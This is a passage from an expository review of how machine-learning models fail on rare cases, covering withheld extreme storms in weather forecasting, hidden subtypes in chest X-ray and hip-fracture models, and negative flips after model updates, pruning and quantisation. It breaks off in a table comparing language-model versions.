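Building physical laws into a model may not solve the problem either. In a tropical cyclone, the winds and the pressure pattern should balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, so the violation can't explain why only one version failed. Frame and colleagues found that forcing their network to conserve water made its flood forecasts worse.

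### Simulated extremes as training data

If no real examples exist, developers can try to simulate some. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based models the most promising source because the simulated storms obey physical laws. But an ordinary simulation produces very few of the rarest events.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) found a way to simulate rare heatwaves with less computation. They ran 400 simulations of a simplified climate model in parallel. At regular intervals, an AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave, and the program copied those and stopped some that were less likely to produce one. The program kept track of the copying so that it could still calculate how rare each heatwave was. The method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400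 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years.

The AI model could not have done this alone. After training on 100 simulated years, it misjudged how often heatwaves occur even on a scale of decades, but it could still pick out the promising simulations. Lancelin and colleagues propose using the resulting heatwaves to train AI models. They don't address whether the simplified climate model's extremes match those of the real atmosphere.

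In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a forecast beginning two days before Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. They adjusted the changes until the forecast storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm reached 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. None of 1,000 sets of random changes of similar size came close.

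Such storms have two drawbacks as training data. The model's grid points are about 300 km apart, which is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, so the storms are poor data for learning about intensity. The method also doesn't show how likely each storm is, so a model trained on many of them could learn to forecast disasters too often.

Generative AI could be another source, although Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such models had not yet produced realistic extremes beyond their own training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, offer some evidence that these models can. They trained a rainfall generator for southeast Texas after removing the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the start of each removed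 storm and had it generate 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. But the researchers had also instructed the generator to produce an extreme storm, so it can evidently generate unseen storms on request, which is easier than recognising that one is coming.

A direct test of any of these methods would be to add simulated Category 5 storms to the training set that has no strong ones, retrain FourCastNet and check whether it can forecast the 20 test storms. In their November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues describe a related idea, training on simulations of warmer climates, as largely untested.

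### Withholding as a test design

The hurricane experiment can serve as a model for testing other predictors on cases beyond their experience.

1. Choose a measure of severity and a threshold, and remove every training case beyond it. Include related records, such as the hours just before a storm's peak.
2. Make a control set by removing the same number of milder cases at random.
3. Train several models from scratch on each set. Fine-tuning a finished model won't work, because it has already learned from the removed cases.
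4. Test all the models on severe cases from a later period, and compare their average scores as well.

Tsao and colleagues point out that the usual random split into training and test data can't replace the first step, because it can put similarly extreme storms in both sets.

Retraining is the most demanding part of this test. Each FourCastNet model took about seven days to train on four graphics processors, so all 25 took the equivalent of about 700 days on one. Using only the two essential training sets, with five runs each, would take about 280 days. Newer models such as GraphCast need much more computing time. In *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say such experiments are uncommon because developers usually spend their computing time on improving forecasts. Small models need much less. For example, a lender could test credit models fitted in calm years by withholding a recession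 from the training data.

Baste and colleagues object that withholding known extremes from training is unrealistic, since nobody would do so for a model meant for use. The test does evaluate a way of building models rather than the finished model, which will have trained on every available storm. But the finished model will face the same problem when a storm is stronger than any it trained on.

Their alternative is to give a trained model invented inputs. They replaced heavy rain in the Swiss records with the amounts that engineers expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the rain increased, the network predicted that a smaller share of it would reach the rivers, which makes little physical sense. This test needs no retraining. It can reveal implausible behaviour but can't measure accuracy, because there is no real flood to compare the forecasts with.

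A long climate simulation can supply extreme outcomes that the historical record lacks. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) trains a model on 36 years of a 1,000-year simulation, compares the extremes it generates with those in 660 years set aside for testing, and repeats this with six different training periods. The simulation provides far more extremes than ERA5 could, but all of them are simulated.

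## Medical images: broad labels that conceal dangerous subtypes

In a collection of X-rays, the label "collapsed lung" covers both patients with an emergency that no doctor has noticed yet and patients who are already recovering. A weather service can pick out extreme days by setting a threshold on temperature or wind speed, but the X-rays come with no comparable number for picking out the emergencies.

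Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem hidden stratification. A class contains unlabelled subtypes that differ in appearance, prevalence and the harm caused by missing them. Serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so the subtype that affects the score least may be the most dangerous.

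### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a treated one is usually harmless, so a program that detects the condition is most useful on X-rays that show no drain.

Oakden-Rayner's group examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors found that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, and then recorded which test cases had one. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When it flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases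 in the test set had a drain, so the network had probably learned to recognise the drain as well as the disease.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. If all three AUCs use the same X-rays as negatives and 80% of the pneumothorax cases have drains, the overall AUC should be 0.91. The reported 0.87 would require a share of about 60%. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used labels that show drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax cases in the collection's official test set, or 63%. The two test sets may differ. By the 2026 count, cases without a drain make up more than a third of all pneumothoraces but less than 4% of the test X-rays.

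The 0.17 gap is a tail gap, not a tail regression, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not compare the network with an older one. Switching to this network could still cause a tail regression, as in the hairline-crack example. If the older model scored 0.90 on cases with drains and 0.80 on cases without, and 63% of cases had drains, the new network would score higher overall (0.88 against 0.86) but lower on cases without drains.

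*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several newer vision-language models, and all but one also did better on X-rays with drains. Their scores were 0.09 to 0.30 higher on an adjusted form of average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true cases above false alarms.

Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they tested one such model, MedCLIP, with a new final layer trained to detect pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. But they also split the X-rays without pneumothorax by whether a drain was visible. If every patient in a group has a drain, spotting it doesn't help a model tell who has a collapsed lung, so this design should produce a smaller gap. The split was also unreliable because a program had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain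 in three of the five X-rays that the researchers inspected.

### Subtle hip fractures

The same kind of gap appears in detecting hip fractures, where no treatment device explains it. A network trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist from Oakden-Rayner's group then sorted the fractures by type. The network had found all 192 fractures where the bone had shifted moderately, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in one of the less common locations.

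Both differences were statistically significant, but the size of the gap for subtle fractures is uncertain. The network missed only about four of them, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses.

### Three ways to find hidden subtypes

The hip fracture result came from the most direct method, in which experts relabel the test set using a fuller list of labels. This takes far less work than relabelling the training data, and a professional body could set a standard list. But experts can only list subtypes they have thought of. Labelling every combination of disease, patient and equipment is also impractical, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

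The drains were found through a review of errors, in which someone looks for a recognisable pattern among the cases a model gets wrong. The reviewer doesn't need to know in advance what to look for, and has to label only the subtypes that seem to cause trouble. But the reviewer must notice the pattern, and if a subtype appears in the test set only three times, there is little to notice even if the model misses all three. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were especially concerned about such rare but serious cases.

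Their third method was clustering, in which a program groups cases of one class that the network represents similarly. People then inspect the groups with unusually high error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. It failed on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The network did poorly on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 for all abnormal X-rays, but the disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, a difference too small to stand out.

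Clustering works only if the network's internal features separate the subtypes. The researchers also ignored groups of 100 cases or fewer, so the 38 subtle hip fractures could not have formed their own group. The results of automated searches are also hard to check because, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) points out, hidden subtypes have no true labels.

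### Scores by disease frequency

Researchers have better data on rare diseases that do have their own label. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect 30 findings in chest X-rays, from enlarged hearts to free air in the abdomen. Teams trained their models on 142,928 X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with labels taken from written reports. The organisers tested the models on 1,400 X-rays whose labels radiologists had reviewed.

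The organisers ranked entries by average precision. To calculate it for one finding, they sorted all the X-rays from most to least suspicious according to the model. At each true case, they took the share of X-rays down to that point that were true cases, then averaged those shares. A score of 1 means every true case ranks above every X-ray without the finding. The final score is the plain average over the 30 findings. The table shows three of the six entries that Dong and colleagues describe.

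| Findings, by frequency | First place | Second place | Sixth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.568 |
| Medium (1–10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.281 |
| Rare (0.1–1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.157 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.038 |

The top two entries lost most of their score between common and medium-frequency findings and very little between medium-frequency and rare ones. The winner did better on very rare findings than on common ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls consistently as diseases get rarer, which is true of the sixth entry but not of the top two.

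That last result is probably due in large part to chance. The very rare group consists of six findings, including pneumothorax. On another of the six, hydropneumothorax (a collapsed lung with fluid as well as air), the winner scored 1.000, the fourth entry 0.167 and the rest close to zero. A test set with a single case would produce these scores if the winner ranked that case first and the fourth entry ranked it sixth. Almost all of the winner's overall lead, 0.585 to 0.483, comes from the six very rare findings. Averaging over findings stops common diseases from dominating the score, but it can make the ranking depend on a handful of X-rays.

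A higher-ranked model also doesn't necessarily detect more disease in use. At the organisers' fixed alarm threshold, the winner's average sensitivity was 30%, while the third-place entry's was 51%.

### Why AUC and average precision disagree

Average precision falls as a disease gets rarer even if the model is equally good at recognising it. Let *p* be the share of X-rays that show the disease, *s* the model's sensitivity and *f* the share of disease-free X-rays that it flags by mistake. The share of its alarms that are correct, called precision, is

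$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}.$$

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, precision is 64% for a disease present in one in ten X-rays, 14% for one in a hundred, and 1.6% for one in a thousand. AUC would be the same in all three cases because it depends only on the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at each threshold.

In *Med-AR*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested a model they call Med-CLIP on 110 findings in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of US hospital X-rays. Its average AUC was nearly the same for common findings (0.876) and rare ones (0.873), but its average precision was 0.401 for common findings and 0.103 for rare ones. A study that reported only average precision would seem to show that the model recognises rare diseases badly.

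The two metrics also give different weight to the top of the list. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays without a disease and two with it.

| | Ranks of the two true cases | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1st and 501st | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 11th and 101st | 0.95 | 0.06 |

A radiologist with time to check ten X-rays would find one patient using Model 1 and none using Model 2. With time to check 200, the radiologist would find both patients using Model 2 but only one using Model 1.

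Dong and colleagues chose average precision because the huge number of negatives can make AUC look reassuring when a disease is rare. Average precision is useful for comparing two models on the same disease and the same X-rays, but it is a poor way to compare common diseases with rare ones, or one hospital with another. In a second part of the competition, three teams tried to detect six findings for which they had no training labels. When the organisers switched from Spanish X-rays to American ones, average precision rose for all three models, although AUC fell for two of them. Several of the findings were much more common in the American set. Bulla, an air pocket in the lung, appeared in 27% of the American X-rays and 5% of the Spanish ones.

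### When rare findings are easier

Rare findings sometimes have higher AUCs than common ones. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, trained three kinds of network on ChestX-ray14 and grouped its 14 findings by how often they appear in the training data. Qiu applied the same code to CheXpert, another large public collection.

| Findings | AUC on ChestX-ray14 | AUC on CheXpert |
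|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 0.731–0.759 | 0.837 |
| Middle | 0.773–0.811 | 0.798 |
| Least frequent | 0.807–0.835 | 0.777 |

Infiltration, a vague term for hazy patches in the lung, is the most frequent finding in ChestX-ray14, with 12,375 training examples. It was also the hardest to classify, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.70. The rarest finding is hernia, with 128 examples, but Qiu notes that the rare group contains findings with a distinctive appearance. The labels may contribute to infiltration's low score, since a program extracted them from written reports and a radiologist's review found many to be wrong. A model can't score well on a finding if the labels used to test it are inconsistent.

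Even within one collection, the pattern depends on how finely the labels divide the diseases. Prabhu and colleagues used 115 findings for CheXpert, whereas Qiu used 13, and Med-CLIP's AUC was slightly higher for rare findings (0.853) than for common ones (0.843). The models also differ, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

The size and appearance of an abnormality can affect detection more than its frequency does. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) set the alarm threshold of nine models so that each would catch 95% of cases. For diseases spread across the lungs, the models then correctly cleared an average of 34% of patients without the disease, but for diseases confined to one spot, they cleared only 15%. The MURA results fit this explanation. Degenerative joint disease was the most common of the three abnormalities that a radiologist labelled, but it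 had the lowest AUC. Metal hardware was the least common and had an AUC of 0.98. Metal is easy to see, whereas degenerative disease is subtle, and the original labels included only 60% of its cases.

ChestX-ray14 is good evidence that a rare disease isn't necessarily hard to detect, but it doesn't show whether a broad label hides a dangerous subtype. Pneumothorax, for example, is in the middle group by frequency, and its single AUC combines patients with and without chest drains.

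### Patients whose history already suggests disease

Researchers can also use medical records to divide the cases under one label. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used notes from patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each finding was before anyone took the X-ray. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), an X-ray model's AUC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest estimated risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. For atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), it fell from 0.83 to 0.74.

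They also paired each patient who had a finding with one who didn't have it but whose history suggested about the same risk. The AUC on these pairs was significantly lower than on the full test set for all 13 findings. For pneumothorax, it fell from 0.879 to 0.722.

One explanation is that the model picks up signs of a patient's medical history in the image, such as traces of earlier treatment, and uses them as a shortcut. Pairing patients by risk makes that shortcut much less useful. But the pairs also contain negative cases that are harder to classify. A patient with a long history of lung disease may have an X-ray that looks abnormal even when the finding in question is absent, and a radiologist might struggle with it too. Wang and colleagues say their analysis can't rule out this other explanation. A second method, which reweighted the patients instead of removing most of the healthy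 ones, produced smaller declines, and only six of the 13 were significant.

These are tail gaps, although the high-risk group is not rare, since it makes up a quarter of the patients. It is also unclear which patients the gaps endanger. When the researchers used one alarm threshold for everyone, as a hospital might, the model's sensitivity was higher in the high-risk group because it gave those patients higher scores whether or not they had the disease. This also led to more false alarms. The model was more likely to miss the disease in patients whose history gave doctors no reason to suspect it.

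### Do better averages make rare findings worse?

Clear examples of a tail regression in chest X-ray models are hard to find, because most of the studies described so far test one model at a time. The next section covers a more direct comparison, between versions of a mammography program.

The nearest case comes from Prabhu and colleagues, who compared Med-CLIP, trained to match X-rays with reports, with the newer Med-AR models, trained to generate reports. On three public collections, the larger Med-AR model had higher AUC and average precision than Med-CLIP on common, medium and rare findings. In MIMIC-CXR, average precision rose by about 0.04 for both common and rare findings, a much larger proportional gain for the rare ones. On the researchers' own collection, with nearly 243,000 test X-rays, the smaller Med-AR model had mixed results.

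| | Med-CLIP | Smaller Med-AR model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all findings | 0.9081 | 0.9135 |
| AUC, rare findings | 0.9227 | 0.9274 |
| Average precision, common findings | 0.4289 | 0.4415 |
| Average precision, rare findings | 0.1897 | 0.1689 |

A hospital that chose by overall AUC would switch to the new model and get a worse list of suspected rare diseases. The researchers found no significant improvement in average precision for rare findings, but they appear to have tested only for improvement. The p-value of 0.993 suggests that declines outweighed gains across the rare findings, so the drop is probably more than noise. The example is still imperfect, because overall performance and performance on rare findings moved in the same direction on each metric. AUC rose for both, and average precision fell for both, but only slightly over all findings. The rare findings are also not necessarily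 urgent.

Among the CXR-LT entries, the second beat the fourth overall, 0.483 to 0.430, but scored 0.143 on pneumothorax, an urgent finding, compared with the fourth's 0.689. These were competing entries rather than successive versions of one model, and the test set had so few pneumothorax cases that the difference could be luck.

*CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure of the same kind, a gap between average accuracy and accuracy on rare cases. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, correctly answered 83% of about 41,000 benchmark questions about chest X-rays. On 1,047 X-rays from an Indian hospital network, it detected only 5% of the fractures and none of the cases of pneumoperitoneum (loose air in the abdomen, often a sign of a perforated bowel). Because these X-rays came from a different source than the benchmark, differences in patients or equipment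 may explain part of the failure.

The same paper also compares an earlier and a later version of one model. Ranjit and colleagues gave their own model, CARE-X, a second round of training that rewarded correct answers, and its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 90.8% to 94.0%. It improved in four of five question categories but fell from 76.0% to 74.9% in the fifth, which covers sizes and measurements. The researchers suggest that rewarding only fully correct answers teaches a model little about getting closer to the right measurement. The higher average concealed this decline, though it was small and affected a type of question that is not especially urgent.

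## Updates that fix many cases and break others

An update that raises a model's average accuracy usually also breaks some cases that the old model got right. Engineers call such a case a negative flip. A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. To count flips, developers have to run both versions on the same cases, which most of the chest X-ray studies did not do.

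### Counting flips

The old model's correct answers consist of those that both models get right plus the negative flips. The new model's consist of the same shared answers plus the positive flips. Subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels the shared part, so

$$\Delta A=\text{positive flip rate}-\text{negative flip rate},$$

where both rates are shares of all test cases. A gain of one point could mean that the update fixed 1% of cases and broke none, or that it fixed 11% and broke 10%.

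Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for *N* test cases as

$$\text{NFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{old model right on case } i,\ \text{new model wrong}\}.$$

One test on ImageNet photographs replaced a small image classifier, ResNet-18, with a larger one, ResNet-50. The error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, a gain of 4.39 points, but the negative flip rate, the share of all images that went from right to wrong, was 4.89%. The positive flip rate, the share that went from wrong to right, must therefore have been 9.28%. On 50,000 test images, the update fixed about 4,640 and broke about 2,445.

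A new model that makes few errors can't break many cases, so comparing flip rates between updates can mislead. Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate, where $E$ is a model's error rate:

$$\text{NFR}_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\text{NFR}}{(1-E_{\text{old}})\,E_{\text{new}}}.$$

The denominator is the flip rate we would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the ResNet example it is 0.698 × 0.259, or about 18%, so the relative rate is 27%.

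The same subtraction works within any subgroup. A tail regression occurs when negative flips outnumber positive flips among the rare cases and the overall score still rises. Negative flips alone don't prove a tail regression, because an update that breaks five rare cases may fix eight other rare cases. A small net change can also result from many flips in both directions. In the hospital example, where the number of hairline cracks found fell from 35 to 30, the new model might have missed five that the old one found, or missed twelve and found seven that the old one had missed.

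### Two versions of a mammography program

A Norwegian study illustrates this with a product in clinical use. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms, on 117,709 screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

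The examinations included 737 screen-detected cancers, which radiologists had found without the program, and 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them. Interval cancers were present in only 0.17% of examinations, but a program could help most with these because the radiologists had not caught them.

The update improved average performance, raising the AUC for all 937 cancers from 0.908 to 0.928. If a score of 10 counts as detection, cancers whose scores rose to 10 are positive flips and those whose scores fell from 10 are negative flips.

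| | Score of 10 in version 1.7 | Score of 10 in version 2.1 | Moved up to 10 | Dropped from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) | 23 | 24 |

The AUC figures fit this pattern. The whole improvement came from cancers that radiologists had already found. For these screen-detected cancers, AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976. The overall AUC is a weighted average over screen-detected and interval cancers, so we can calculate that the AUC for interval cancers was about 0.76 in the old version and 0.75 in the new one, a difference that could be rounding error.

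So the study shows no gain for interval cancers, but it doesn't prove a decline. The uncertainty depends on the total number of flips. If *u* cases move up and *d* move down among *n*, the standard error of the net change is about $\sqrt{u+d}/n$, which here is 3.4 percentage points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of seven points to a gain of six.

Version 2.1 also had a slight advantage in this comparison because it gave a score of 10 to 10.7% of examinations, compared with 10.1% for the old version. Of the 642 additional examinations with the top score, only 46 were cancers. If both versions had given the top score to the same share of examinations, the new one might have detected slightly fewer interval cancers than the old one.

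Some interval cancers, however, were not visible at screening, so no program could have found them by looking for a tumour. Larsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists had missed 20–30% of interval cancers. Of the 24 interval cancers whose scores dropped from 10, both radiologists had rated 20 as normal. The old version may have given some of these a 10 for the wrong reason, and the researchers did not check whether it had marked the right place.

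A drop from 10 to 9 can still matter. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that used version 1.7, two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10 and only one read the others. Under that rule, if the score of an examination with cancer drops to 9, one radiologist reads it instead of two.

### Which cancers gained and lost the top score

Counting every cancer equally ignores how dangerous each one is. Pathologists grade invasive breast cancers from 1 to 3 by how abnormal the cells look, and grade 3 cancers tend to grow fastest. Among the invasive screen-detected cancers with a known grade, 6 of the 10 that lost the top score were grade 3, compared with 9 of the 45 that gained it.

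That difference comes from only ten cancers, so it is less alarming than it looks. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and grade was one of several characteristics the researchers compared. More grade 3 cancers also gained the top score than lost it, so this is not a tail regression. The full counts for both kinds of cancer are more informative.

| Invasive cancers of known grade | Moved up to 10 | Dropped from 10 | Net change |
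|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected, grade 1 or 2 (443) | 36 | 4 | +32 |
| Screen-detected, grade 3 (139) | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Interval, grade 1 or 2 (105) | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Interval, grade 3 (79) | 8 | 10 | −2 |

Nearly all the gain was in lower-grade cancers found at screening. Across both kinds of cancer, 17 grade 3 cancers moved up and 16 dropped, so the update at best helped grade 3 cancers less. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 84% to 95% for grade 1 but only from 89% to 91% for grade 3. Having less room to improve doesn't explain the smaller gain for grade 3, because the update removed 66% of the misses for grade 1 and only 20% for grade 3.

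Results for smaller groups are more worrying but less reliable. Among triple-negative interval cancers, which are hard to treat, one moved up and four moved down. Five changes are too few to establish a decline, and a subgroup picked because it looks worst may look that way by chance.

There are few enough negative flips for experts to review each one. For three of the 11 screen-detected cancers that lost the top score, both radiologists had independently recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Reviewing those three images might reveal a weakness in version 2.1 that neither AUC nor a flip rate would show. They come from two Norwegian centres that used one manufacturer's machines, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

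### Why retraining moves errors

Version 2.1 had a new design and more training data, but an update can change which cases a model gets wrong even if developers change neither. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting numbers. Both were right on 78.3% of ImageNet's test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on another 5.2%.

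As in the stress-test experiments described earlier, training runs that differ only by chance can reach about the same average accuracy with different errors. Easy cases are right in nearly every run, but cases that are ambiguous to the model may be right in one run and wrong in the next, and the average does not favour either outcome.

The images that flipped tended to be ones that a group of models was uncertain about. But many uncertain images did not flip, so uncertainty was not a reliable sign of a flip. Starting both models from the same pretrained network didn't prevent flips. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, the negative flip rate between two such models was 7.8%.

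Rare cases may be especially prone to flipping, because few training examples constrain the model's answers to them. Yan and colleagues did not test this.

### Training methods that reduce flips

A developer can avoid negative flips entirely by keeping the old model, but then nothing improves. The aim is to keep the old model's correct answers while still fixing its mistakes. The most common method is distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old model's outputs as well as to match the true labels. Yan and colleagues add this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

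$$\sum_i\left[\alpha+\beta\,\mathbf 1\{\text{old model right on case } i\}\right]D_i .$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on case *i*. The weight α sets the penalty for differing from the old model on every case, and β adds to that penalty on cases the old model got right. With α = 1 and β = 5, the negative flip rate between two ResNet-18 models fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

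Both parts of the weight are needed. The flip rate was still 5.25% when the new model imitated the old one only on cases the old one got right, and 3.90% when it imitated the old one equally on all cases. Giving extra weight to the cases the old model got right, without any imitation, reduced the rate only to 5.72%, and on iNaturalist it made flips more common.

Averaging several models also helps, since it cancels much of the randomness of individual training runs. When Yan and colleagues used the average of 16 models as the old version and the average of another 16 as the new one, the negative flip rate was 1.70%. But running 16 models for every prediction takes far more computation than running one.

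Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, address updates that add new classes. They trained an old model on half of ImageNet's classes and a new one on all of them. A model picks the class with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest of the others. Adding classes can shrink the margins of the old ones, because a new class may score higher than the previous runner-up. With ordinary retraining, the error rate on the old classes rose from 25.55% to 28.40%.

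One method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training, so the model has to learn larger margins for the old classes to offset it. The bonus is removed when the model is used, but the larger margins remain. To keep performance on the new classes from falling, the method also distils from both the old model and an ordinarily retrained one.

| Training method | Negative flip rate | Error on old classes | Error on all classes |
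|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% |
| Distillation from the old model | 8.09% | 27.73% | 32.69% |
| Distillation from an ensemble | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% |
| Margin-preserving training | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% |

Margin-preserving training had the fewest negative flips, and its error on the old classes was lower than the old model's. Distillation from an ensemble had the lowest error over all classes, so a developer who chose by average error would have picked a method with more negative flips.

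Neither study reports flips separately for rare cases. Removing a third of all negative flips could leave every flip on a rare disease in place. Distillation also passes on the old model's mistakes, which is a drawback if the old model recognised rare cases poorly.

### Pruning and quantisation

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some of the model's internal numbers to zero, and quantisation stores them with less precision. Compression usually lowers the average slightly, so harm to rare cases is not strictly a tail regression. The harm can be just as hard to notice, because developers accept a compressed model when its average has barely changed.

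In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet models at each level of pruning. Setting half of the weights to zero lowered overall accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At 90% pruning, overall accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes were affected in this way. Quantisation to eight bits did less damage, leaving accuracy at 76.5% and affecting 119 classes.

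These counts include classes that gained, although the average loss was much larger than the average gain. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so the 68 that passed at 30% pruning are weak evidence. Not all disagreements between the pruned and unpruned models were clear errors, either. People who examined a sample of the images involved judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images.

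Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rarity more directly, using medical images, in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They pruned models for chest X-rays and skin lesions with four methods, removing up to 95% of the models' numerical weights. With all four methods, it generally took less pruning for rarer conditions to lose a fifth of their average precision than for common ones. Rarer conditions also tended to lose more at the highest level of pruning. The researchers suggest that a model stores common diseases in many overlapping ways and rare ones in few, so pruning is more likely to remove something that a rare disease depends on.

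The damage from pruning depends heavily on the method. Two of the four methods removed numbers from a finished model without further training, so their results make the damage look worse than it would be with careful pruning. The best method selected what to remove before the model was trained on the medical task, and at low to moderate levels of pruning it sometimes improved results for individual conditions.

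Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, found an even stronger effect of the pruning recipe. He pruned a small program that sorts network traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks, by removing 80% of the numbers in every layer. Half of the types suffered material damage. The 16-point fall in average accuracy revealed some of this damage, but not which attacks the program had stopped recognising. The cause was pruning the tiny first layer from 192 numbers to 38. Leaving those 192 alone prevented almost all the damage, so most of it was not an inevitable result of compression.

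Quantisation causes many flips even when accuracy hardly changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and test. The median share of questions that flipped in either direction was about five times the median change in accuracy. Compression left accuracy exactly the same in 145 combinations, but in 128 of these the original and compressed models got different questions right. Models that answer questions about images behave similarly. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), storing such a model's numbers in four bits flipped 265 of 9,000 answers but barely changed accuracy.

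*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises a study by Hua and colleagues that tested 50 quantised models for social bias. Answers that the original model was unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones. The overall bias score moved by less than 2%, but differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%.

If models tend to be less sure about rare material, quantisation should harm it first, and two studies of rare words support this. In *TARQ* (2026), storing eight speech-recognition models in four bits hardly changed their overall word error rate, and the damage was mainly in rare words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantised small language models could still write a rare word when a prompt supplied it, but could no longer define it. A test that only checked whether the word appeared would have missed the loss.

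### Flips between versions of language models

Developers replace language models often and usually announce each new version with higher average scores. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models on exam questions, mathematics and programming. The table shows some of the results on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics).

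| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
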